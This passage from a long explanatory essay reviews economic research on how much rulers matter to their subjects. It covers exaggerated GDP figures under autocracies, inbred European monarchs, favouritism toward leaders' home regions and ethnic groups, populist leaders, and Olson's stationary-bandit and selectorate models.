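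Biases of this kind make the belief's popularity poor evidence for it, though Easterly stresses that they do not show it is false. High growth would also be more common in autocracies even if all rulers were equally good, because growth there is more volatile. Autocracies tend to be poorer, more dependent on commodity exports and more prone to civil war, all of which make growth more volatile. When Easterly controlled for nine such factors together, he could no longer detect a separate link between autocracy and volatility, although a link remained with some shorter lists of controls.

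### Growth that may not have happened

Autocrats can also make their records look better by exaggerating economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite measurements of brightness at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light. The same increase in brightness went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, which suggests that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, a government would report true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study.

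The inference assumes that, without manipulation, brightness would track growth equally well under both kinds of government. This could be wrong if, for example, autocracies had industries that produce more income for the same light, but differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electrification did not account for the gap. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate. A 2018 draft by Martinez lists low-growth years and the run-up to elections among such times. Manipulation explains that pattern better than differences in industry do. Democracies may exaggerate too. In a working paper that also uses night lights, Chan and co-authors found that overstated growth in democracies tended to precede a rise in support for the government.

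When autocrats all exaggerate growth by the same proportion, they look more different from one another than they are. If true growth under two of them differed by 3 points a year, the reported difference would be about 4. Comparing autocrats with their predecessors and successors does not solve the problem, since a ruler who lies will look better than an equally good successor who publishes honest figures. For recent decades, correcting the figures would probably leave even fewer autocrats who raised growth than Rizio and Skali counted.

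### Rulers whose effects outlast them

Defenders of great leaders can reply that these methods miss the rulers who mattered most, those who changed their countries permanently. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their approach would give Nelson Mandela or Deng too little credit for lasting changes.

An invented case shows why. A country grows at the same rate as its region for ten years, until a reformer permanently raises its growth by 4 points. The reformer rules for ten years, followed by two successors who rule for fifteen years each and change nothing. Growth under leaders other than the reformer averages 3 points above the region. With γ at 0.5, the method subtracts half of that average, which leaves the reformer a lead of 2.5 points before shrinkage. The same calculation gives each successor a lead of about 2.6 points.

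Easterly and Pennings tested a partial remedy by comparing leaders only with their predecessors, which stops a reformer's success from counting as a country effect. The share of leaders who stood out barely changed, at 6.5 percent, and the best and worst leaders were the same. Deng's estimated effect was still indistinguishable from zero when they dropped the comparison with other Chinese leaders, because the noise remained. Rizio and Skali allowed for delayed effects by crediting autocrats with growth nine years later, and again found about as many autocrats who seemed to raise growth as chance would produce.

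These checks do not fully answer the objection. The first still gives a ruler no credit for growth after leaving office, and the nine-year delay is arbitrary and cannot separate a ruler's legacy from a successor's work. But if the objection is right, growth during a ruler's own years in office is an even poorer guide to whether the ruler was good. A claim that a ruler made a permanent change has to rest on historical evidence about what the ruler decided and what would have happened otherwise. George Washington set a precedent by retiring after two terms. Easterly and Pennings think this precedent probably spared the United States damaging struggles over the leadership, but that it would be close to impossible to estimate its effect on growth.

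## Rulers' ability and education

The leader effects estimated so far combine what rulers want with how well they can achieve it. If most of the effect comes from ability, differences in values explain less of how subjects fare. Separating the two requires rulers whose ability varied for reasons unrelated to their aims or to the state of the country. Europe's hereditary monarchies come close to this, because heirs usually took the throne regardless of ability, and centuries of marriage between relatives had left some of them badly impaired.

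In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 reigns in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They took their ratings from Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at MIT who graded monarchs' intellects in a 1913 book. Woods rated the rulers capable in 123 reigns, incapable in 128 and neither in 88. He also graded how each state did during the reign, considering its finances, armed forces, trade, farming, territory, law and order, political liberty and the general condition of the people. When a ruler's ability was one standard deviation higher, the state's performance was, on average, 0.62 standard deviations higher.

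That correlation proves little by itself, because the same man graded both the rulers and the states. Someone who knows a reign went well may conclude that the king was clever. A thriving state might also have produced better-prepared heirs.

### The two Carloses

Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding as a source of chance differences in ability. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for the child of first cousins, 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for the child of siblings.

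Carlos II of Spain, who died in 1700, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for only 12.5. The rest was "hidden" inbreeding from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and he could not govern or choose capable ministers. Woods called him an "imbecile" and described poverty, hunger and disorder in Spain under his rule. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of only 3.9. He chose capable ministers, and Spain's finances, trade and farming improved.

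The same comparison across many reigns gives an estimate of what ability does. The first step is to measure how much a ruler's ability falls as inbreeding rises, and the second is to measure how much the state's results fall. If inbreeding harms the state only by making the ruler less able, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of ability. Coefficients were available for up to 238 of the reigns:

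| Outcome | Change in outcome per standard deviation of inbreeding | Change in ability (standard deviations) | Implied effect of one standard deviation of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| State performance | −0.25 standard deviations | −0.31 | +0.8 standard deviations |
| Territory | −4.7% | −0.29 | +16% |
| Urban population | −3.9% | −0.29 | +14% |

The calculation would be misleading if royal families married relatives for reasons that also affected the next reign. For example, a dynasty in trouble might have married its children to their cousins to keep its lands, and the next king would then have been both inbred and in charge of a weak state. Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only hidden inbreeding, which leaves out the part due to the parents' own close kinship. The effect on state performance was almost the same, and the effects on territory and urban population were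 somewhat larger. They also asked six historians of European monarchy whether nobles knew that inbreeding could harm their children's health or ability, and none had seen evidence that they did.

Inbreeding affected temperament as well as intellect. Ottinger and Voigtländer, in *Supplement to History's Masters*, estimate that about three quarters of its effect on state performance came through cognitive ability and about one quarter through traits such as emotional stability. They call this exploratory, and the first figure is shaky because it depends on how closely Woods's grades for rulers matched his grades for states, the correlation that the inbreeding method was meant to avoid relying on.

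Most of the harm came from the most inbred 30 percent of rulers, so the results are better evidence that impaired rulers can do harm than that brilliant ones can do good.

### How far to trust Woods

Woods was a eugenicist who believed that marriage among successful dynasties bred superior rulers. This bias would have led him to overrate inbred monarchs, so it can't explain the finding that inbreeding lowered ability.

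A more serious worry is that Woods may have judged rulers' ability by how their states did. A research assistant regraded the rulers from encyclopedias without using Woods's work, and reached the same verdict in 98 of 171 cases and the opposite one in 20. When one set of grades came from Woods and the other from the assistant, the link between ability and performance fell from 0.62 to about 0.4. Ordinary disagreement between graders would cause some of that fall, but some of it probably reflects a tendency to rate kings as clever because their states succeeded.

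The link between inbreeding and territory avoids the problem because measuring it requires only family trees and maps. Ottinger and Voigtländer tested this link by shuffling the inbreeding coefficients among each state's monarchs 1,000 times. Only 2 percent of the shuffles produced a larger loss of territory than the real data. The figure was 10.7 percent for urban population, so that result is less secure.

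Woods tried to leave moral traits out of his grades for intellect, but his notes suggest that he did not entirely succeed. He praised Carlos III as "just, and sincere" and described Peter III of Russia as dissolute and violent. Some of what the study counts as ability may therefore be good character.

### Whether subjects lived better

Larger kingdoms and more city-dwellers do not show that anyone lived better. A king's urban population can rise because his cities grow or because he captures new ones. Ottinger and Voigtländer separated the two and found that nearly all of the effect of ability came from cities won or lost. In cities that a ruler held throughout the reign, one standard deviation more ability raised the population by only 0.4 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Under Maria Theresa, whom Woods considered able, Austria lost Silesia to Prussia but took enough of Poland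 to end up 7 percent larger. This gain counts in her favour on the measure, even if the Poles opposed it.

Ottinger and Voigtländer found more encouraging results when they had an assistant go through Woods's text and grade separate aspects of each reign, adding information from encyclopedias. A one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability improved living conditions by 0.45 standard deviations, law and order by 0.53 and agriculture by 0.67. The estimate for political liberty was smaller, at 0.30, and less certain. These grades share the weaknesses of Woods's own, and the researchers assumed there was no change where the sources mentioned none.

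War records, which depend less on opinion, show that states under more able rulers lost a smaller share of their battles and spent fewer years in foreign wars. A one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability reduced the share of years spent in such wars by 11 percentage points, which must have spared many subjects from conscription, plunder and taxes.

Ability also seems to have raised incomes slightly. In the six states with suitable estimates of historical income, a one standard deviation increase in a ruler's ability added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in income per person. Over a typical reign of 14 years, this would make subjects about 3 percent richer. The effect is far smaller than the 1.5 points a year that Jones and Olken estimated for leader quality after 1945. The shuffling test that found no substantial effect of European monarchs on growth could easily miss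 an effect this small.

### Rulers checked by parliaments

Ability made almost no difference where institutions constrained the ruler. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on each monarch from 1 to 7 for every year. England's score fell from 5 to 1 in 1629, when Charles I dissolved Parliament and began to govern without it. Because rulers could remove or accept limits themselves, Ottinger and Voigtländer used the average score from shortly before each reign and classed rulers with an average above 4 as constrained.

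For unconstrained rulers, an increase of one standard deviation in ability raised territory by 14 percent and urban population by 16 percent. For constrained rulers, both estimates were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Only about 5 percent of reigns were constrained, so this evidence is thin, but a second measure, the frequency of parliamentary meetings, gave a similar result. The effect of ability disappeared where parliament met in about half of all years. In England, Woods's grades for rulers and for the state were correlated before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament grew stronger.

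Parliaments may therefore have protected some countries from increasingly inbred kings while also holding back able ones. But this part of the study covered only territory and urban population. A parliament might refuse to pay for a king's conquests and still leave him free to treat people at home well or badly.

### Educated leaders

Nobody has graded modern leaders' intellects on the scale that Woods did for monarchs, so economists have used education as a rough substitute. Besley and colleagues found that growth fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points when death or terminal illness removed a leader with a postgraduate degree, compared with 0.05 points for a leader without one. The obvious interpretation is that educated leaders did more for growth than their successors, who were often less educated.

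Leaders did not go to university at random, which makes the effect of their education hard to isolate. A degree can reflect a rich family, good connections or a political system that chooses its leaders carefully. *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, Besley and Reynal-Querol's study of more than 1,400 leaders between 1848 and 2004, found that democracies were about 20 percent more likely to select highly educated ones. A president with a law degree may have come to power at the head of a reforming coalition. If the coalition collapsed when the president died, growth would fall even if the president's education had done nothing to raise it.

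Education can also change what leaders believe. In *Leaders' Education and Economic Liberalization*, Li, Xi and Yao (2018) found in data from more than 140 countries that educated leaders did more to liberalize their economies, especially if they had studied economics or natural science. They treat education mainly as a source of ideas. A ruler who opens the country to trade because of something learned at university may be no more able than one who keeps it closed.

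Close elections deal with part of the selection problem, because luck largely decides who wins. Brown (2017), in *Economic Leadership and Growth*, collected the educational backgrounds of 1,681 heads of government and found 41 close elections in which one leading candidate had studied economics and the other had not. When an economics graduate replaced a leader without that training, growth rose by 1.53 points in the first year. When the new leader had no economics training either, growth fell by 1.24 points, a difference of about 2.8 points between the two groups.

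General ability does not explain this gap well. The gap remained when Brown left out graduates of highly selective universities, and a similar but smaller gap in a broader sample remained after controlling for advanced degrees. Leaders with advanced degrees in science, engineering or medicine did no better than others, and perhaps slightly worse. Brown suggests that investors acted early because they expected tax cuts. Economics graduates who won close elections eventually cut the top rate of personal income tax by about 23 percentage points more than other new leaders. Such a cut might come from a belief about what makes economies grow or from a wish to please the rich, and neither is a matter of competence.

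The 2.8-point gap is also suspiciously large. It is nearly twice Jones and Olken's estimate for a full standard deviation of leader quality, and it comes from democracies, where other tests found little or no leader effect. Only 16 of the 41 elections brought in a leader trained in economics to replace one who wasn't, so a few unusual cases could have produced much of the gap. Brown also cites an earlier study by Hira that found no long-run benefit from leaders trained in economics. In Brown's larger sample of all leadership changes, the benefit appeared under presidents but not under prime ministers, who usually have less personal power. This is consistent with the pattern among the monarchs.

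### Ability in the service of a ruler's aims

Subtracting the part of the leader effect that is due to ability doesn't show how much is due to values, because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose that a clumsy ruler who wants to help subjects raises their incomes by 1 percent a year, and an able one with the same aim raises them by 3 percent. Suppose also that among rulers who want to strip their subjects of everything, a clumsy one lowers incomes by 1 percent a year and an able one by 3 percent. The difference between good and bad intentions is then 2 percentage points a year among clumsy rulers and 6 among able ones.

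If half of these rulers meant well and half meant harm, a study of ability alone would show no average effect on incomes, even though ability triples the importance of the ruler's values. The monarchs' ability did improve living conditions on average, which suggests that many of them wanted things that also helped their subjects, such as public order and a healthy treasury. This doesn't show that they cared about their subjects, and it cannot show that values were unimportant, because the study used chance differences in ability and had no such differences in values.

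Ability multiplies the effect of a ruler's values, but it also prevents disasters that no ruler wants. Carlos II did not want to ruin Spain, and a more capable king with the same wishes would probably have done less damage. But when a ruler's aims are harmful, subjects are better off if the ruler is incompetent. In the invented famine, the ruler who sold the north's grain to pay for a palace would have done less harm if the carts had broken down on the way to the port.

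## Rulers' loyalties and convictions

The traits closest to a ruler's values are whom the ruler cares about and what the ruler believes in. Nobody can observe either directly, but favouritism can show in where a government builds roads and clinics. If a region does better whenever someone from there rules the country, the ruler's identity matters to the people who live there. The growth studies would miss this effect, since moving money from one region to another can leave national income unchanged.

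### Brighter lights at home

In *Regional Favoritism* (2014), the economists Hodler and Raschky used satellite images to measure the night-time brightness of 38,427 regions in 126 countries from 1992 to 2009. They found that regions were brighter when the country's leader came from there than when the leader didn't. Because they compared each region with itself, permanent advantages such as a good harbour cannot explain the difference, and they adjusted for each country's average in each year to remove national booms and slumps. A rising region might also be more likely to produce a leader, so they looked separately at regions that were about to do so, and concluded that the leaders caused the difference.

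A leader's birth region became about 4 percent brighter at night, which corresponds to about 1 percent more regional income. In countries with weak political institutions, the gains were about 30 percent in light and 9 percent in income. Hodler and Raschky describe the extreme case of Gbadolite, the remote ancestral town of Zaire's dictator Mobutu. He gave it a $100 million palace complex, an airport that could handle Concorde, and the country's best water, electricity and medical services.

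Düben, Hodler and Raschky (2026) confirmed the basic finding in *Regional Favoritism*, using new satellite data and many more countries, and again found a larger effect where institutions were undemocratic. The timing of the effect is less certain. In the original study, leaders took a few years to start helping their regions, and the benefit disappeared after they left. Bora (2025), in *Birthplace Favoritism Revisited*, used sharper images from 2012 onwards and found that the benefit began at once and lingered after the leader left.

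Leaders also favour their ethnic groups. *Ethnic Favoritism* (De Luca, Hodler and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to ethnic homelands in about 140 countries from 1992 to 2013. A homeland was 7 to 8 percent brighter when a member of its group ruled, which implies about 2 percent more income. It was no brighter than usual in the two years before the leader took over, so growing prosperity probably did not bring the leader to power. The extra light had gone two years after the group lost power. About a quarter of leaders were born outside their ethnic homelands, so the researchers could check that they were not just measuring favours to birthplaces.

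### One president with and without rivals

Kenya comes close to providing both comparisons that would isolate a ruler's influence, because it changed presidents while remaining an autocracy and later changed its political system under the same president. Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, ruled from independence in 1963 and banned the main opposition party in 1969. When he died of natural causes in 1978, his vice president, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, took over the one-party state. Moi allowed other parties to compete in 1992, after foreign donors suspended aid, and stayed in office until 2002.

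Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Democracy*, traced where these presidents built roads. They divided each district's share of national road spending by its share of the population, so a score of 1 means a proportionate share. This measures ethnic favouritism because one ethnic group formed a majority in 38 of Kenya's 41 districts. Under Kenyatta, Kikuyu districts scored about 1 while opposition was legal and more than 2 after it was banned. Kalenjin districts rose from about 0.5 before Kenyatta's death to almost 3 under Moi's autocracy, then drifted back towards 1 after 1992.

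Burgess and colleagues tested whether the favoured districts were simply the best places for roads. They ranked possible links between towns by the towns' combined population divided by the distance between them. They then simulated a network of the same total length as the real one, paving the highest-ranked links first. The simulated network did not favour the president's group under either political system. Old Michelin road maps, which Kenyan officials did not help make, also showed that presidents favoured their own groups under autocracy.

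Moi presumably still cared about the Kalenjin after 1992. He won the elections of 1992 and 1997 with the help of widespread fraud, but a freer press and a more active parliament left him less able to act on that loyalty. People outside the two presidential groups, about 70 percent of the population, had received less than their share of road money in each of the 23 years of autocracy.

Burgess and colleagues' conclusion that democracy largely eliminated the favouritism is a little too strong. Across all the years, autocratic presidents gave their own districts extra spending worth 1.72 times the national average per person, and democracy reduced this by 1.32. The remaining 0.40 could be due to chance or real. For paved roads, estimates of the favouritism that remained under democracy ranged from below zero to 1.88, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for.

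### Why democracy does not always help

The worldwide evidence on ethnic favouritism is less encouraging than the Kenyan evidence. De Luca and colleagues found favouritism in both democracies and autocracies. It tended to be strongest in regimes between the two, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kenya had an intermediate regime of this kind for most of the time that Burgess and colleagues count as democratic.

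The disagreement may arise partly because a president who can no longer favour people in one way can do so in another. Kenyan presidents gave their own ethnic group 65 percent more cabinet posts than its share of the population would imply, and democracy did not reduce this. Night lights could reflect many kinds of favour, including transfers, tax cuts and public jobs, so they may capture favouritism that does not appear in road budgets.

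Another reason is that elections can reward favouritism. De Luca and colleagues point out that favours to leaders' ethnic groups persist in democracies, although favours to their birthplaces disappear. A birth region is usually too small to decide a national election, but an ethnic group may be large enough. Democracy may therefore discourage favours that come from personal attachment but encourage those that win votes.

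### Affection or the purchase of support

Whether favouritism reveals a ruler's values depends on the ruler's motive. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi spent heavily on his birthplace, Sirte, and moved most government departments there. He may have done so because he loved the town, but he may also have wanted a loyal base, and he made his last stand there in 2011.

Burgess and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that a ruler can favour a group without feeling affection for it. The president in their model wants only to keep as much tax money as possible, taxes everyone equally, and needs the support of one ethnic group to stay in power. Constraints on the president limit spending per person on any group to θ times the national average. If θ is 1, all groups must receive the same amount per person, and a higher θ allows more discrimination.

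The president in the model spends heavily on the home group and gives the other group as little as the constraints allow. The home group tolerates the high taxes because it would do even worse under a president from the other side. The president gives it just enough to keep its support, and both groups would be much better off under an honest government. A president who loved the home group might build the same roads, so the Kenyan figures don't show whether the motive is affection or the need for support.

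A better test is to look for favours that win no political support. *One Mandarin Benefits the Whole Clan* (Do, Nguyen and Tran, 2016) studied 603 officials in Vietnam, where the Communist Party fills all important posts and officials have little need to please voters. Each official has a legally recorded home commune, where their father's family comes from. A commune has at most a few thousand households, too few to help an official's career.

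In the three years after an official's promotion, the official's home commune gained an average of 0.23 extra types of infrastructure, such as a market, an irrigation system or a radio station, or about one for every four promotions. Home communes showed no such gain before the promotion, which counts against the possibility that thriving communes produced successful officials. Similar communes in the same district gained nothing, although an official building a political base would have had reason to help the whole district. The favours were concentrated in areas where families used more of their income for ancestor worship and for sending money to relatives.

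Do and colleagues also considered whether the officials wanted the new facilities for themselves, but they would hardly have used them, since they lived in cities and were unlikely to retire to a village. It is also unlikely that promotion simply let them pass on better information about what their communes needed, because they were already well connected. However, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish concern for the people back home from a desire for their gratitude and admiration. Either would count as one of an official's values, since an official may want admiration for its own sake, but only concern for the people gives weight to their welfare. An official who wanted admiration might prefer a conspicuous building to a useful one.

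This is the best evidence that affection plays a part, but it concerns officials, not rulers. The effect was clear for middle-ranking officials and undetectable for those at the top, perhaps because their communes already had what they needed. *Appointed Public Officials and Local Favoritism* (Baskaran and Lopes da Fonseca, 2017) found something similar in a democracy. Employment grew faster in the home towns of appointed west German state ministers, and the researchers attribute this more to attachment to home than to electoral calculation. However, these ministers lived in the towns they helped, so they may also have benefited personally.

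The evidence suggests that national leaders favour their own ethnic groups both to win votes and out of affection. De Luca and colleagues found that leaders' ethnic homelands became brighter at night around elections in which the leader's office was at stake, as one would expect if leaders were buying votes. Yet leaders barred by term limits from running again showed no less favouritism than others. That suggests affection, although a departing leader might also want to help a successor from the same group. *Wedded to Prosperity* (Bomprezzi, Dreher and colleagues, 2024) finds that foreign aid also goes to the birth regions of leaders' spouses, particularly around elections, and that it does less good there than elsewhere.

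Some supporters may be loyal without material rewards. *Explaining ethno-regional favouritism in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) argues that people gain "psychic goods", such as satisfaction, from having one of their own in power, and questions whether material favouritism is widespread in Africa today. If this is right, a ruler who still sends money to their own group is more likely to be acting from affection, because the group would have been loyal without it.

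### Populists and the economy

Economists have also tried to measure how countries fare under leaders with one political outlook, populism. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, define populists as leaders who divide society into the true people and a corrupt elite, and claim that they alone represent the people. The researchers searched 770 books, chapters and articles for descriptions of almost 1,500 leaders, and identified 51 clear populists who governed between 1900 and 2020. Only a few became outright dictators, so the evidence is mostly about elected leaders.

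"Populist Leaders and the Economy" compares each country with a "synthetic" twin, an average of other countries weighted to match its economic path before the populist took office. The twin's later growth is an estimate of what would have happened under someone else. After 15 years, income per person was 10 percent lower under populism than in the twin, a loss of about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. The loss was larger under left-wing populists but also appeared under right-wing ones. Trade declined, debt and inflation tended to rise, and courts and the press lost some of their freedom.

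The main difficulty is that populists often come to power after an economic crisis, which might have held back growth under any leader. Funke and colleagues tried to address this by also matching countries on past crises and institutional quality, and the loss remained, though they accept that no method is perfect. A twin can match past growth without matching the public anger that brought the populist to power, and that anger might have pushed another leader into costly policies too. The average populist stayed in office for eight years, so some of the 15-year loss built up under successors.

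Even if populist rule caused the whole loss, the leaders' convictions may not have. The definition concerns how leaders campaign and govern, and a leader can denounce the elite without believing what he says. Populists' economic policies also differ. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Viktor Orbán in Hungary pursued business-friendly policies, while others borrowed and spent. The decline in trade suggests that many populists kept their promises to protect domestic industry, but a leader can keep a promise out of conviction or because supporters would punish him for breaking it. A sincere populist who cares greatly about subjects' welfare may also make them poorer because of a false belief about tariffs.

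### Experience and personality

A ruler's earlier life is easier to document than a ruler's convictions, but it is a poor guide to them. If former rebel commanders started more wars than former lawyers, their convictions would be only one possible explanation. Fighting might have taught them to believe that force works, or made them better at using it. They might have joined the rebellion because they already enjoyed danger. Or they might have come to power with thousands of armed veterans who expected rewards, in which case a lawyer who inherited the same veterans might have gone to war too.

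Evidence from study abroad is just as ambiguous. If rulers who attended university in a democracy are more likely to hold free elections at home, they may have learned to value liberty there, or they may have learned how much money foreign governments will give to countries that hold elections. Or a democratic movement may have chosen them because they had lived in a free country, and would have demanded elections from anyone else it put in power.

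Personality ratings seem to measure a ruler's character more directly. Researchers ask historians or other experts to fill in a personality questionnaire about a leader, or they analyse the leader's speeches. But the experts usually know how the reign turned out, and may describe a ruler as cold because the subjects starved. Woods's grades for monarchs had the same weakness. Researchers can avoid it by using only speeches made before the outcome, but aides write many speeches, and a ruler who cares nothing for the poor has good reason to pretend otherwise.

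A ruler's trait can also affect subjects through the way other people respond to it. If queens fought more wars than kings, it might be because queens were more aggressive, or because neighbouring kings thought a woman would be easy to defeat and attacked her. In the second case, the harm to her subjects would still be a leader effect, but her own wishes would not have caused it. Counting only the wars that each ruler started would help separate the two explanations, though a queen who expected an attack might strike first.

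### Measuring benevolence

Favouritism shows at most how much more a ruler cares about some subjects than about others. Suppose that a ruler tries to maximise

own consumption + a × welfare of the home group + b × welfare of everyone else

If a ruler favours the home group purely out of affection, this shows that the ruler cares more about that group (a) than about everyone else (b), but not how much the ruler cares about either. A ruler for whom both are zero neglects every region equally and so looks impartial. A ruler with a at 0.6 and b at 0.5 builds clinics across the country and a few extra at home. Night-light data would identify the second ruler as biased, although people outside the home group would be far better off under that ruler.

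No study has yet measured benevolence, the weight that a ruler gives to subjects' welfare in general. A study would need decisions in which the ruler gave something up to help subjects and got no money, support or praise in return. Rulers rarely face such decisions, since people who are helped tend to be grateful and people who are neglected may rebel. A good example would be a ruler who keeps sending grain in secret to a province too weak to threaten anyone. The secrecy would make the motive credible, but researchers would have difficulty finding such a case because of it.

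## When self-interest leads a ruler to build and when to plunder

A ruler who cares nothing for subjects may still build them roads and protect them from thieves, because richer subjects pay more tax. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) makes this argument by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit robs a village and moves on, so he has no reason to leave anything behind. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he gets more in the long run if he lets them keep enough to make work worthwhile and keeps other bandits away.

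Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but suppressed bandits there. Most of the people he taxed apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. Olson concluded that governments of large populations usually began when men like Feng settled down, called their theft taxation and gave themselves grand titles.

Olson used the term "encompassing interest" for such a ruler's selfish stake in the whole country's output. He compared the ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle, not to a wolf. But the ruler also has a monopoly on force and will use it to take as much as possible.

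### How much a selfish ruler takes and builds

Suppose that the people of a small kingdom would produce 100 coins a year without taxes, and that each percentage point of tax discourages them from producing one of those coins:

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

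A selfish ruler chooses a tax rate of 50 percent because it brings in the most revenue. A higher rate would shrink output so much that the ruler would collect less. Olson thought that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain had collected all the tax revenue they could.

The same ruler will pay for roads, courts and other public goods if they increase tax revenue by more than they cost. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, set out the calculation, which comes from earlier work by McGuire and Olson. The ruler chooses the tax rate t and the spending on public goods G to maximise

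t × output − G

An extra coin spent on roads raises output by some amount, and the ruler collects a share t of it. The ruler therefore keeps spending until the last coin raises output by only 1/t coins. If t is 0.5, the ruler stops when the last coin adds 2 coins to output, of which 1 comes back as tax. Society would gain from further spending until the last coin added only 1 coin. (A government that had to raise the money through taxes that discourage work should stop somewhat earlier than that.)

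A selfish ruler can spend far less than the ideal amount and still achieve most of the possible gain. Suppose that in a bigger kingdom, spending G coins on roads raises output by 20√G coins, so that the last coin adds 10/√G. The selfish ruler spends 25 coins, which raises output by 100, for a net gain of 75. The ideal amount is 100 coins, which would raise output by 200, for a net gain of 100. The ruler therefore achieves three quarters of the possible gain with a quarter of the ideal spending. If the country had no roads before, this ruler could easily look benevolent.

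Democratic leaders may govern better than autocrats even if they are just as selfish. Suppose the revenue-maximising tax rate is one third, so that the last coin of tax reduces national output by 3 coins. An autocrat gains that coin but loses 1 coin of revenue from the fall in output, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that earns a third of the country's income from its own work would lose another coin in earnings, so it would prefer a lower tax. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proved that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of the country's income, it redistributes nothing.

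A selfish ruler can also leave kind officials with nothing useful to do. Azfar and McGuire imagine a province whose governor cares only about its people and may raise extra taxes to build more roads. When the ruler already takes half of output, each extra coin of tax destroys 2 coins of output by discouraging work, and the roads it pays for add 2 coins. Output stays the same and the people are a coin poorer, so the governor doesn't raise the tax.

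This reasoning assumes that the ruler wants revenue, which is itself an assumption about their values. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson himself thought that autocrats' appetites for military power, prestige and territory harmed their subjects far more than palaces did. If one ruler spends revenue on a harem and another spends the same amount on a war of conquest, the difference could matter more to their subjects than the tax rate.

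### Short reigns and royal heirs

A ruler's encompassing interest in the country's prosperity protects subjects only if the ruler expects to stay in power long enough to benefit. Suppose a herd of cattle is worth 1,000 coins and yields 100 coins a year in tax. A ruler who expects to rule for thirty years would collect 3,000 coins by taxing the herd. A ruler who expects to fall within the year does better by seizing it.

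A short expected reign discourages building too. Suppose a road costs 100 coins and adds 20 coins a year to output for twenty years. A secure ruler who taxes output at 50 percent gets back 200 coins and so builds it. A ruler who charges the same tax but expects only five more years in power would get back 50 and so does not. Because that ruler receives only an eighth of the road's total benefit, the benefit would have to be eight times the cost for the ruler to break even, and it is only four times.

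Even an autocrat who plans to rule for decades cannot make binding promises, because no court can enforce them. Subjects know that a ruler who falls ill or faces a coup might seize their savings, so they invest less than the ruler would like. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property. He thought that fast growth under strong dictators lasted one or two reigns at most.

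Olson expected dynasties to help, because a king who cares what his heir inherits has reason to plan beyond his own death. Wanting one's children to inherit a rich kingdom is a value, but a king can hold it without caring about his subjects. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, tested the idea on leaders from 1874 to 2004 and found that growth was higher under hereditary leaders, but only where constraints on the ruler were weak. They liken hereditary rule to an informal bargain that gives rulers better incentives.

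Besley and Reynal-Querol also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end when growth was poor. This fits the idea of a bargain in which a family keeps the throne only if it governs well, but it also makes the main comparison less reliable. If poor growth ends dynasties, countries with lasting economic problems will tend to lose theirs, and hereditary rulers will look better than they are. According to *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025), hereditary leaders made up only 6.4 percent of the sample. An heir with good incentives may also be unable to act on them, as with the inbred kings of Europe.

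### Income from minerals

Owning a gold mine does not by itself change Olson's calculation or give a ruler reason to neglect everyone else. If a coin spent on roads brings back more than a coin in tax, a greedy ruler will still build them, however much gold there is.

Mineral wealth changes a ruler's incentive to build when it leads the ruler to stop taxing. Collecting tax from farmers takes officials and may provoke revolts, so a ruler with a large income from mining may not bother. Without a share of what the farmers produce, the ruler has no selfish reason to build them roads. The ruler still needs a railway from the mine to the port and miners fit enough to work.

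Mineral wealth can also pay for the soldiers and bribes that keep a ruler in power. A ruler with this money may prefer that subjects stay poor, if prosperity would help them to organise. Millemaci and colleagues cite a similar criticism of Olson by the political economist James Robinson, who argued that secure property and the rule of law tend to threaten a dictator's hold on power. In that case, a ruler might refuse to build a road even if it would return many times its cost.

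### Whom the ruler must please

Olson's model leaves out the people whose support a ruler needs. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts with them. The selectorate is everyone with a potential say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler must keep to stay in office. In a democracy, the coalition may be close to half the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

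Suppose a ruler of a million people has a million coins to spend. Spending them on clinics would be worth 3 coins to each person, including the ruler's supporters. If the ruler depends on 100 generals, dividing the money among them gives each one 10,000 coins, so they would all prefer the money. If the ruler depends on 500,000 voters, each would get only 2 coins, so they would prefer the clinics. A selfish ruler will therefore bribe the generals in the first case and build clinics in the second.

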